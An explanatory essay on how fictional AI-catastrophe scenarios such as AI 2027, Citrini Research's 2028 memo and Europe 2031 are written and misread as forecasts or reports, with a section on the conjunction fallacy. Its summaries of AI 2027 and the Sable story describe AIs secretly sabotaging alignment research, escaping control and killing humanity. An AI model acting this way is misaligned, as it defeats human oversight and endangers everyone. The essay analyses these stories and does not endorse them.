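# Fictional scenarios as public warnings about AI, and how they are mistaken for reports

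## Fictional warnings about AI and three ways of misreading them

A fictional warning about artificial intelligence (AI) is an invented account of harm from AI that a researcher, campaigner or analyst publishes to make a risk easier to grasp. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published on 22 February 2026, is written as an investment firm's memo from the summer of 2028. In it, companies have replaced office workers with AI, the workers have cut their spending, US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies' shares is 38 percent below its peak. Citrini Research described the memo in its preface as "a scenario, not a prediction", but some readers still misread it.

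### Warning of a danger that has no past

*Emergencies* (World Health Organization, 2020) describes risk communication as an exchange of information, advice and opinions between experts or officials and the people who face a threat. It says the ultimate purpose is to enable everyone at risk to make informed decisions. By that standard, a warning fails if it frightens people without helping them decide what to do, however many people read it. A published story is also at best half of an exchange, because readers cannot ask the author how likely its events are.

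For most dangers, the person giving the warning can point to past cases. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new drug that may damage the liver. Doctors do not yet know how often it will, but they know what liver damage looks like and what its consequences are. There are far fewer past cases for AI. In October 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. Curi described the first significant real-world harm from unsafe AI as still to come, though the article also covers a smaller case in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean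 bank customers.

The thin record may also affect the audience. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, attributes to six speakers the argument that people do not grasp the danger viscerally, that the absence of a past catastrophe makes them complacent, and that the delay leaves fewer ways out. None of the six measured complacency, but writers of fictional warnings act on this diagnosis.

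Analysts need invented events even when they have no public to persuade. Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula for the total loss up to a time *t*:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ

Here *n* is the number of catastrophes up to that time and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. To use the formula, an analyst has to say how large the losses might be and how probable each size is, which requires knowing what could go wrong. Nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with AI, so Carpenter and colleagues sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An analyst who counts only those that have happened falls into what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. If no catastrophes have been recorded, that analyst will estimate the danger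 at or near zero, but the lack of recorded catastrophes is a poor reason to believe the estimate.

Once someone has imagined an event and written it up as a scenario, others can estimate its odds and its cost. The US government already makes insurers do this for terrorism. In a 2024 request for data, which Carpenter and colleagues quote, it described a hypothetical car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest, and asked each insurer what it would lose. Carpenter and colleagues propose a permanent version of this exercise for AI. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, underwriters (the specialists who price insurance) would independently estimate the probability and loss for each, and decision-makers would work from the summary. Carpenter and colleagues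 expect this to temper overreaction as well as complacency, because underwriters would give implausible scenarios a low probability.

When a scenario is published directly on a website, no underwriter has estimated how likely it is. Readers get only the story and have to judge its probability themselves.

### Scenario, forecast, report, hoax and satire

These kinds of text can look alike on a screen, but they differ in what the author claims about the events and what the author wants the reader to believe.

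| Form | What the author claims | What the author wants the reader to believe |
|---|---|---|
| **Fictional scenario**: an invented account of events that could happen, told as a connected story | These events are possible | The events are invented, and the danger deserves thought |
| **Forecast**: a statement of what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability | This will happen, or will happen with these odds | The event is as likely as the author states |
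| **Report**: an account that claims its events have happened | These events happened | The events happened |
| **Hoax**: an invented account that its author presents as a report | These events happened, which the author knows to be false | The events happened |
| **Satire**: an invented account that mocks a target by imitating or exaggerating it | Nothing about the events, something about the target | The events are invented, and the target is ridiculous |

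Climate scientists distinguished scenarios from forecasts long before anyone wrote them about AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, described scenarios as alternative images of the future "without ascribed likelihoods" and forecasts as statements of the outcomes considered most likely (IPCC, 2007). The glossary in the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* adds that a scenario should rest on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as technological change and prices. An author can therefore reasonably publish a scenario while thinking it improbable. Critics can show that it is incoherent, but they can't refute it by waiting to see whether it comes true, as they can with a forecast.

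Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes two AI forecasts, each consisting of an event, a period and a probability, with no story. Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI systems with the wrong goals will have ended normal life for the reader, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war.

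A scenario's format does not show whether it is meant as a prediction, so readers have to look for a statement of its aim. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025) tells a story with dated events about an invented company, yet it states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy". *Europe 2031* (Juijn, Petropoulos et al., 2026) uses the same format but describes its storyline as "not meant to be a prediction".

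A sentence of that sort is often also a fiction label, which is any notice that the events are invented, such as a preface, a genre name, a caption or a spoken announcement. Hoaxers omit the label, and satirists may keep it small and rely on absurdity instead. *As the Doomsayers Grin* (Potts, 2026) begins like a newspaper story, with a Chicago dateline and the true date of publication, 5 December 2026, and then has one Professor Hallass-Outtahere discover that humanity "had once again failed to become extinct". The professor's name and the word "satirical" in the site's category for the piece show that it is fiction.

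### Three errors

A reader can misread a fictional scenario by believing that its events happened, by believing that its author predicts them, or by taking its background claims as fact.

Anyone who took the hospital robot videos of September 2026 for real footage believed in events that never happened. Lead Stories' *Videos Of Medical Robots Run Away From Reality* (2026) describes a humanoid robot in a blue gown running from the police through city streets, under text styled like live television news. Lead Stories found that many of the clips were made with AI tools. One clip had the caption "This isn't staged," which makes it a hoax, intended more to get clicks than to warn. Some posts in the same trend carried the hashtag #AIVideo, a rough fiction label for viewers who noticed it. Honest speakers can also cause this kind of false belief. In 2023, news outlets treated a US Air Force officer's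 hypothetical story about a rogue drone as a simulation that the service had run.

A subtler mistake, which even professionals make, is to believe that the author is predicting the events. The headline of Invezz's *S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028* (2026) attributes this claim to Citrini Research as a plain statement about the future. The article itself describes a scenario and hypothetical events, but the headline leaves that out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, called the memo a "thought exercise" and its 2028 "fictional", but in the same article wrote of what Citrini "forecasts" and "predicted". Mike Pearl, who once published a book of hypothetical scenarios, wrote in Gizmodo's *Yet Another Piece of AI-Pilled Speculative Fiction Has Gone Dangerously Viral* that an author can be completely open about the method and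 "readers will still think you're predicting the future". Pearl had told readers not to base decisions on the book, but some of them still wrote to ask for advice.

*AI 2027* is misread in a different way, because its authors did mean it as a prediction. The mistake is to take the year in the title for the date when they expected human-level AI. In November 2025 they added a note to prevent this, explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year at the time of publication, while their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. The median is later than the mode when an author thinks a long delay is quite possible, because the later years together are more likely than 2027 even though no single one of them is.

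Background claims are the hardest of the three to guard against. Every scenario sets invented events in a mostly real world, which the author has to describe. Citrini Research wrote that white-collar workers "represented 50% of employment" and drove roughly 75 percent of discretionary consumer spending, in a passage looking back on a fictional memo from the firm dated January 2027. Lichtenberg repeated both figures as present fact, writing of the workers who "currently make up" half of US employment. The figures may be right, but a reader cannot tell from the passage whether the firm looked them up or invented them for the story. Knowing from the preface that the events are invented doesn't help, because any of the surrounding facts could still be real or invented. A reader can understand that no crash has happened, and that nobody has predicted one, and still accept a statistic they would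 have checked in an argument.

Few readers in February 2026 could have believed that the events in Citrini Research's memo had already happened, because the memo carried a future date. But that date also made it easy to mistake for a prediction. Texts with future dates are usually forecasts, investment firms publish forecasts all the time, and Citrini gave figures for its crisis to the decimal point, as in a real data release. Only a sentence or two in the preface countered that impression, and those are lost when someone shortens the text to a headline.

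A future date shows that a scenario is fictional only until that date passes. Citrini Research included made-up headlines in the memo, some dated late 2026. In one, credited to Bloomberg and dated October 2026, the software company ServiceNow announces that it will cut 15 percent of its workforce. In February, that date was plainly in the future, but to someone who sees the headline alone in December, it looks like ordinary two-month-old news about a real company.

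People may also act on a story without misreading it. An investor who knows that Citrini Research invented the crash can still sell, because other investors look likely to sell or because the memo has drawn attention to a real company's weakness. Share prices did dip after the memo came out. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Curi said that the company's teams work through scenarios to prepare and do not treat them as inevitable. The insurers who priced the Atlanta bomb also used a scenario without mistaking it for a report. Acting on a story in this way may still be unwise if the event is very unlikely and the precaution is expensive.

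### The case for and the case against

Defenders of fictional warnings say that they make an abstract danger concrete. *Europe 2031* explains its choice of a novella with two invented characters by saying that it is one thing to read about AI's impact in the abstract and another "to feel it in your bones." Wennerberg thought the bare forecasts by Hubinger and Shlegeris lacked this effect, because Hubinger's sounded like a fun fact and Shlegeris's was buried in dry qualifiers. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that writing a scenario also helps the writers, who have to fill in the whole picture and so notice questions that a vague claim would have let them pass over.

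Critics reply that these stories frighten people without giving them evidence. Pearl says that an author of speculative fiction starts from the apocalyptic ending and works backwards, writing only the steps that lead there, so a story that leads smoothly to disaster is weak evidence that the disaster will happen. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) draws on three decades of imagined cyber-disasters in American policy debates to argue that such narratives work through fear, that the news media then treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat, and that the warnings often backfire.

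Citrini Research may have shown very clearly how a collapse in office work could spread to mortgages, but a reader can follow every step and still not know how likely that is. The trading firm Citadel Securities answered the memo within days, using current economic data to challenge the evidence for its scenario, as Fortune (2026) reported.

A separate objection is that stories about future catastrophe draw attention away from the harm AI does now. The technology critic Paris Marx, whom Wennerberg cites, thinks they serve to hype AI companies' products and play down more ordinary damage. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the question contested and cites Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people who read narratives about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, grew more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current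 harms. This is evidence against distraction in individual readers, but it doesn't show whether such stories change how funders and regulators allocate their limited money and time.

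## How AI catastrophe scenarios are written

Before *AI 2027*, many people had argued that AI systems might take over, but few had worked out how a takeover would unfold month by month. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026) that the team wanted to fill this gap. Writing such a scenario means deciding where the story starts and ends, when each event happens, who takes part, which details are real, and where to tell the reader that the rest is invented.

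### Where the story starts and which way it runs

Scenario writers often start close to the present, where readers can check the early events against what they know. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and opens in the middle of that year, with unreliable AI assistants that people can ask to order a burrito. *Europe 2031* came out in June 2026 but opens in January 2025, so its first year and a half was already in the past. Citrini Research instead started its scenario in June 2028 and looked back.

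Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* in chronological order, drafting one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending, and their account is the only evidence readers have for this. If it is accurate, Pearl's complaint that such authors start from the apocalypse and work backwards does not apply to them.

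They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, group games that simulate the development of human-level AI. According to the *About Us* page of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario, the game starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose that moment because it is the last one in their scenario "that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". All of the games had cyberattacks, some had an invasion of Taiwan, and a few ended in a third world war. The games can show how many ways events might go from the April 2027 starting point, but they can't test whether the world will reach it.

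Writing forwards also has a problem, which Lifland described to Filan. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely event will leave it out every month. Yet over two years, if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 percent. A storyline made only of the most likely steps is therefore calmer than reality would probably be. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more strange events, but each one would also have given critics something very improbable to point to.

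A writer who works backwards avoids this trap by assuming the strange event from the start. The Citrini memo began with a question from Alap Shah, the firm's friend and co-author, which Citrini Research put at the top of its preface: what if optimism about AI turns out to be right, and that is bad news for markets? The question supplied the ending, so Shah and Citrini only had to find causes that could lead to it.

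### Dates, names and numbers

*AI 2027* advances a few months at a time until the end of 2026 and then month by month, because its authors expect AI to speed up AI research. Dates like these make a scenario look like a chronicle, and they also make it possible to show that its predictions were wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted that scrutiny, writing that concrete predictions let people "evaluate years later who was right".

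*AI 2027* invents its leading American company, OpenBrain, "to avoid singling out any one existing company", and also invents its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Most of the setting is real, including the chipmakers Nvidia and TSMC and the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In the scenario, a whistleblower leaks a memo to the New York Times in October 2027, and the paper runs the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". An invented company name is a weak fiction label, but it remains when someone copies out a single paragraph, and a reader can look up OpenBrain and find that no such firm exists. Citrini Research's scenario lacks that label because it uses real companies such as ServiceNow.

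Figures and notes also make scenarios harder to tell apart from reports. One chart in *AI 2027* compares the computation used to train two real models, GPT-3 and GPT-4, with that used to train OpenBrain's fictional Agent-1. It gives Agent-1's total as 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, about 200 times GPT-4's. A panel beside the story lists OpenBrain's 2026 revenue as $35 billion, and the text has numbered notes like those in a research paper.

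After the research, someone has to make the scenario readable. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027*, and his co-authors say that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Lifland considers this rewriting a very large part of the scenario's success, although Alexander spent much less time on the scenario than the others. The journalist Tom Chivers did the same job for *Europe 2031*. How convincing readers find these scenarios therefore depends partly on rewriting that added no evidence.

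The last decision is where to put the label, and how much to say there about the odds.

| Text | What it shares with real reports | What is invented | What its authors say about its likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Dated entries, charts, notes, linked research papers | The leading AI companies, their models, all later events | Their best guess, much less certain after 2026 |
| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | The title, date and market data of an investment memo | Events and economic data from after February 2026 | Not a prediction; a possible extreme risk, with no odds in the preface |
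| *Europe 2031* | Real events up to June 2026, policy recommendations | Two main characters, all later events | Not a prediction; plausible enough to take very seriously |

Journalists had trouble deciding what to call *AI 2027*. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it a forecast in the headline, then described it in a single sentence as "a report and website" containing "a detailed fictional scenario". Each term fits part of the work.

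### The forecasts behind *AI 2027*

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had the overall vision for the project. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. They published the story with research supplements that forecast how much computing power AI companies would have, when AI would match the best programmers, how fast it would improve after that, and what goals it might have.

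The takeoff forecast, a supplement on the speed of improvement, divides progress to superintelligence into stages. For each stage it estimates how long human researchers would need on their own, then shortens that time to allow for help from AI. A stage that would take people three years takes one year if AI triples their pace. In the story this multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027 and about 50 by September, which is why the milestones come so close together. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, an AI that can replace its human researchers in August, and an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task by December.

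Lifland told Filan that the story came only partly from the supplements. The computing forecast came early, and the team copied its numbers into the text. The forecast of AI goals began as a list of hypotheses, from which the team picked the likeliest for the plot, though Lifland recalled giving that one only "maybe 10% or 20%". But they finished the work on dates late, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting most of it. The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's median when drafting began. The supplement on dates mainly explains the team's reasoning, so readers who take it as the calculation behind the title overestimate how much support the title had.

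In the scenario, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, the numbers needed to run it, in early 2027. This narrows the American lead. By September OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, has goals of its own and is secretly sabotaging the research meant to keep it under control. The company's safety team collects evidence, but it is inconclusive. A committee of executives and officials must then vote on whether to race on or slow down, with OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, two months behind.

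In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4 designs its successor to share its goals, the new AI spreads through government and industry, and the AIs build robots that build more robots. The United States and China sign a deal to merge their systems, without knowing that both have turned against them. In 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design, which works, although the company has only a few months to test it. A similar deal with China follows, but this time the American AI is loyal to its makers.

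The authors wrote the race ending first and thought it the more likely of the two. Lifland told Filan that they added a second partly to see what success would require and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They also tried for some time to write a happier version in which humanity gets much longer than a few months to solve the problem, but they could not find a believable way for the rival governments to allow it. That failure is evidence that the authors hold a view of politics they don't state outright in either published ending. It is weaker evidence about politics itself, since another team might have found a way.

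The two endings are not equally likely, and neither is advice. *AI 2027* says in a note that the slowdown branch "is not a recommendation". Readers can open other notes at the points in the story where the authors' confidence drops. In one, at the end of 2026, *AI 2027* explains that the forecast up to then mostly extends existing trends, and that progress from human-level research to superintelligence could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the plot. In another, in October 2027, it compares guessing a superintelligent AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. These notes are unusually frank, but readers have to stop reading the story to open them.

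### How the authors revised their dates

In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, Kokotajlo moved his median for human-level AI from 2027, the year in the title, to 2028. Lifland's median was 2031. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their public forecasts over the years. The table gives their medians for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The row for April 2026 comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

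| When they said it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About a year and a half earlier | About a year and a half earlier |

Several newspapers reported that the forecast dates had moved later but got the size of the change wrong. The Guardian and the Independent, among others, compared the old single most likely year, 2027, with figures that a new forecasting model produced from median estimates, so some of the apparent delay came from the change of statistic. Comparing 2027 with Lifland's January 2035, for example, gives a delay of at least seven years, but Lifland's own median had moved by less than four. AI Futures Project conceded that the mistake was easy to make because the authors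 had not displayed their old medians prominently.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had co-written the scenario, checked it against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress on the measures for which they had given numbers was running at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They had predicted that by mid-2025 the best AI would solve 85 percent of the problems in a standard programming test, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario.

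In the scenario, the final climb begins in January 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, which moves the start of the climb to the end of 2027. The following year of the story would take about a year and a half, ending in mid-2029. This method works only while real events follow roughly the same course as the plot.

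*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace by August 2026 at between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's. It marked the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss, because the authors had seen no sign of the Chinese government pulling the country's AI companies into one national project, as it does in that chapter.

Forecasts then moved earlier again. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that result less than a 4 percent chance. All of them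 now expect that, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, AI will advance enough in 2027 that a company would rather keep its automated researchers than its best human ones. They put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

The scenario's authors turned away from their forecast for the title year and returned to it within twenty months. They deserve credit for changing their minds in public when the evidence changed, but the reversals also show that no one should have relied heavily on the exact year at any point. Someone who opens the story today finds the plot unchanged since April 2025, with a short note and a link to the newer forecasts.

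Kokotajlo had written one earlier scenario, in 2021, about the years up to 2026. More than a year before ChatGPT, it anticipated training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. The more accurate a scenario is, the more it will look like a report once its dates have passed. Alexander remarked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who didn't notice the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario could take it for a slightly garbled history.

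### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research borrowed a much narrower form, the investment memo, and opened it with bad news: "The unemployment rate printed 10.2% this morning". "Printed" is traders' slang for the release of an official figure. The next sentences, in the same clipped style, add that the figure was 0.3 points worse than expected and that the market fell 2 percent in response. The memo then goes back to explain how things reached that point, starting from a stock market boom in October 2026 in which the S&P 500 came close to 8,000.

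*AI 2027* leads readers through events toward an outcome that they may doubt, whereas the memo presents its outcome as settled fact on the first page, leaving readers to ask what caused it, as any analyst would after a crash. The podcast Askwho Casts AI lists section titles for its audio version that resemble those of a real post-mortem, including "How It Started", "From Sector Risk to Systemic Risk" and "The Daisy Chain of Correlated Bets". The memo ends by returning the reader to February 2026, when there is still time to prepare.

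In a short preface, Citrini Research denied that the piece was "bear porn or AI doomer fan-fiction", said that its only purpose was to model a scenario that others had neglected, and hoped that readers would be better prepared for "left tail risks". These are the unlikely and very bad outcomes at one end of a probability distribution. An investor would therefore understand that the scenario is unlikely. Other readers could easily miss this, because the term is jargon and no number goes with it.

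The wording of the label has a second weakness. The preface ends with a present-tense sentence that is already part of the fiction, "This is the CitriniResearch Macro Memo from June 2028". The disclaimer and the start of the fiction therefore share a paragraph, and the firm's real name appears in both. Fortune called the memo "financial fiction". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) called it "a self-published work of fiction" and suggested that it had helped to cause that week's dip in the market.

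### A novella about Europe

Kokotajlo told the interviewer Jasmine Sun that the team hoped to inspire many other people to write scenarios about AI. *Europe 2031* is one result. A group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote it, most of them in their free time. It names *AI 2027* as a major inspiration and thanks the AI Futures Project for its help. Daan Juijn, one of the group, had reviewed *AI 2027* before it came out.

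The actors in *AI 2027* are companies, governments and AI systems, and readers don't follow any individual's life. *Europe 2031* changed this form by telling its story as a novella, through two invented characters. Readers already know that novellas are invented, so the form labels the story as fiction in a way that a memo or timeline can't.

The story covers real events from January 2025 to June 2026, beginning with the release of R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and including the Paris AI summit and the disappointment over OpenAI's GPT-5. The imagined events start in August 2026. In 2027, criminals use a freely available AI model for a wave of ransomware attacks, and the organisations that had switched to weaker European software are hit hardest. In 2029, the United States starts rationing access to its best AI by country and puts most of Europe in the second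 tier. By 2031, the United States is moving to seize ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the whole chip industry depends on, and Europe has to choose between becoming an American protectorate, handing the future to China and declining alone. An epilogue set in 2034 looks back on the alternatives that were available in June 2026.

A summary of *Europe 2031* separates the real part from the fictional part with the headings "How we got here" and "What could happen next", which is clearer than anything in the Citrini memo's preface. However, the real part contains arguments as well as events, so the headings do not settle every background claim. The summit took place, for example, but the statement that its €200 billion fund was "mostly repackaged money and hoped-for private investment" is the authors' judgement. A reader who has just checked that the summit happened may accept that judgement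 without checking it.

The authors give no probability for the storyline. They say that the exact dates and events are not the point, and that they have tried to keep the story consistent and "traceable to dynamics visible today". They also write that "we do not mean to hide from criticism behind a cover of fiction". They expect to have got things wrong and invite corrections. The promise has limits, because showing that one event is improbable does not contradict authors who never called it probable. Critics can still challenge the story's causal claims, for example that buying European software would leave public services easier to hack.

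*Europe 2031* also has a more openly political aim. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that their scenario was not a "recommendation or exhortation", while *Europe 2031* is partly "an attempt to shake the continent into action". It makes five recommendations, the first of which is massive investment in computing power and its supply chains. Readers therefore have a reason to look harder at the plot, because each imagined disaster shows Europe suffering from a lack of the leverage that the recommendations are meant to supply.

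### A takeover story inside an argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, mostly argues directly that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The middle of the book includes a short story about Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its makers' control and eventually destroys humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their conclusion on the chapters surrounding the story, so if a reader finds one of Sable's moves far-fetched, they can give up that move and keep the conclusion. Lifland takes a similar view of the biological weapon in *AI 2027*. He told Filan that the team thinks the outcome is "overdetermined" once everyone defers to AIs with the wrong goals, and that the weapon is just the mechanism they chose to write down. But a reader who is moved by Yudkowsky and Soares's story and skips their argument has no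 grounds for sharing their confidence, which is far greater than any expressed in the other three texts about their plots.

The book's label is also harder to lose than the Citrini memo's preface. Someone who reads the book in order reads several chapters of argument before Sable appears, and so knows what the story is for.

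## Why a detailed story seems more probable than it is

Adding an event to a scenario may make the scenario more convincing, but it can't make it more likely. Under the conjunction rule, the probability that two events both happen is never higher than the probability of either one, because each happens whenever both do. A story with ten events is therefore at most as likely as its least likely event.

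A story with many steps is usually much less likely than any one of them. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. At 90 percent a step, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A reader can therefore be right that every step is very likely, even though the whole story will probably not happen.

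Those figures give the chance of the whole story. The ending alone may be more likely, because it could also come about in other ways. Much of the disagreement over what scenarios prove comes from confusing these two probabilities.

### The conjunction fallacy

The futurist Jamais Cascio observed in *The Foresight Paradox* (2011) that the more certain and detailed a forecast is, the more readily people accept it and the less likely it is to happen. Psychologists had already been studying the error behind this, the conjunction fallacy, for decades. People commit it when they judge several things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

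Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. Linda was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, 85 percent of the students chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Doctors made the same mistake about patients. When 103 internists ranked possible symptoms by how likely they were, an average of 91 percent ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

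Two further experiments dealt with future events, as scenarios do. The first involved 245 students. The second involved 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. In both experiments, one group estimated the chance that something would happen in 1983, and another estimated the chance of a more detailed version that included a cause.

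| Who judged | Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
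| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

The forecasters thus gave an invasion and a diplomatic break together more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave the break alone. Each group saw only one of the two statements, as Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, so nobody could have misread "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

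Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to the causal link. They also told 171 students about a secretive businessman under police investigation and had them rank possible findings. When the list included the possibility that he had killed an employee, 23 percent of students ranked it above drug addiction. When the list said he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 percent did. The motive rules out killings for revenge or in self-defence, so it can only lower the probability. A scenario writer who explains why a company ignores a warning, or why an AI deceives its makers, adds the same kind of detail.

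It is less clear how often people make this mistake outside the laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke it, but they also found that changing the question could make it less common. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked for numbers out of 100 men, and also how many of the men were over 55, only 11 percent made the mistake. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, a later series of experiments, found fewer errors when people had a mild incentive to answer correctly, and far fewer when they could consult one or two others. A committee that discusses a scenario is therefore somewhat less likely to make the mistake than a person reading it alone.

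The experiments also don't show which group was wrong. Forecasters who read only about a diplomatic break may have guessed too low because they didn't think of an invasion. A detailed scenario can correct this mistake by reminding readers of a cause they had overlooked, but it can't justify rating the detailed version as more probable than the outcome alone.

### Imagining an event

Imagining an event may make it seem more likely even without a causal explanation. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining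 a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it had no effect on their predictions of the team's record. Students who also explained the imagined event gave much the same answers as those who only pictured it. Carroll interpreted the results as a sign that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that imagining a disease can make catching it seem more or less likely, depending on how easily people can picture it. Someone who tries and fails to picture an AI catastrophe may therefore dismiss it, and may take it seriously after reading a vivid scenario, without relying on evidence about AI in either case.

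Scenarios may be more useful to the people who write them. Wicke et al. (2019), in *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis*, cite research in which training in writing scenarios made analysts' forecasts somewhat more accurate. Goodwin and Wright (2025), in *Can Narrative‐Based Scenarios Support Quantitative Judgmental Forecasting?*, found little evidence that scenarios reduce bias in forecasts, though they argue that scenarios make forecasts more acceptable. Biased forecasts can become more acceptable in the same way.

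### Yudkowsky's argument against fictional evidence

Long before co-writing the story of Sable, Yudkowsky had grown tired of people who answered any mention of advanced AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. The argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) runs roughly as follows:

1. Storytellers have to entertain an audience, and what entertains an audience is not always what is likely to happen.
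2. A story can't contain a probability distribution. Its author has to pick one line through the future and can never write "I don't know".
3. People then give this mass of detail a short name, such as *The Matrix*, and treat it as one idea.
4. The hardest part of an open question is finding the possibilities that deserve attention. Anyone who starts by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped it.
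5. Viewers don't believe the film, but they remember it and reason from it as though it had happened somewhere else.
6. A story's events are therefore no evidence about the future, and anyone who makes a claim about AI has to argue for it directly.

Yudkowsky illustrates the second premise with a parody of a novel no one would read, in which the hero carries a titanium Space Sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent.

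The fourth premise uses an idea from information theory, in which one bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Picking out one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely futures takes 100 bits, and after 98 bits four futures remain. People who debate *The Matrix* are arguing as if only those four were left, though nobody has supplied the 98 bits of evidence needed to rule out the rest.

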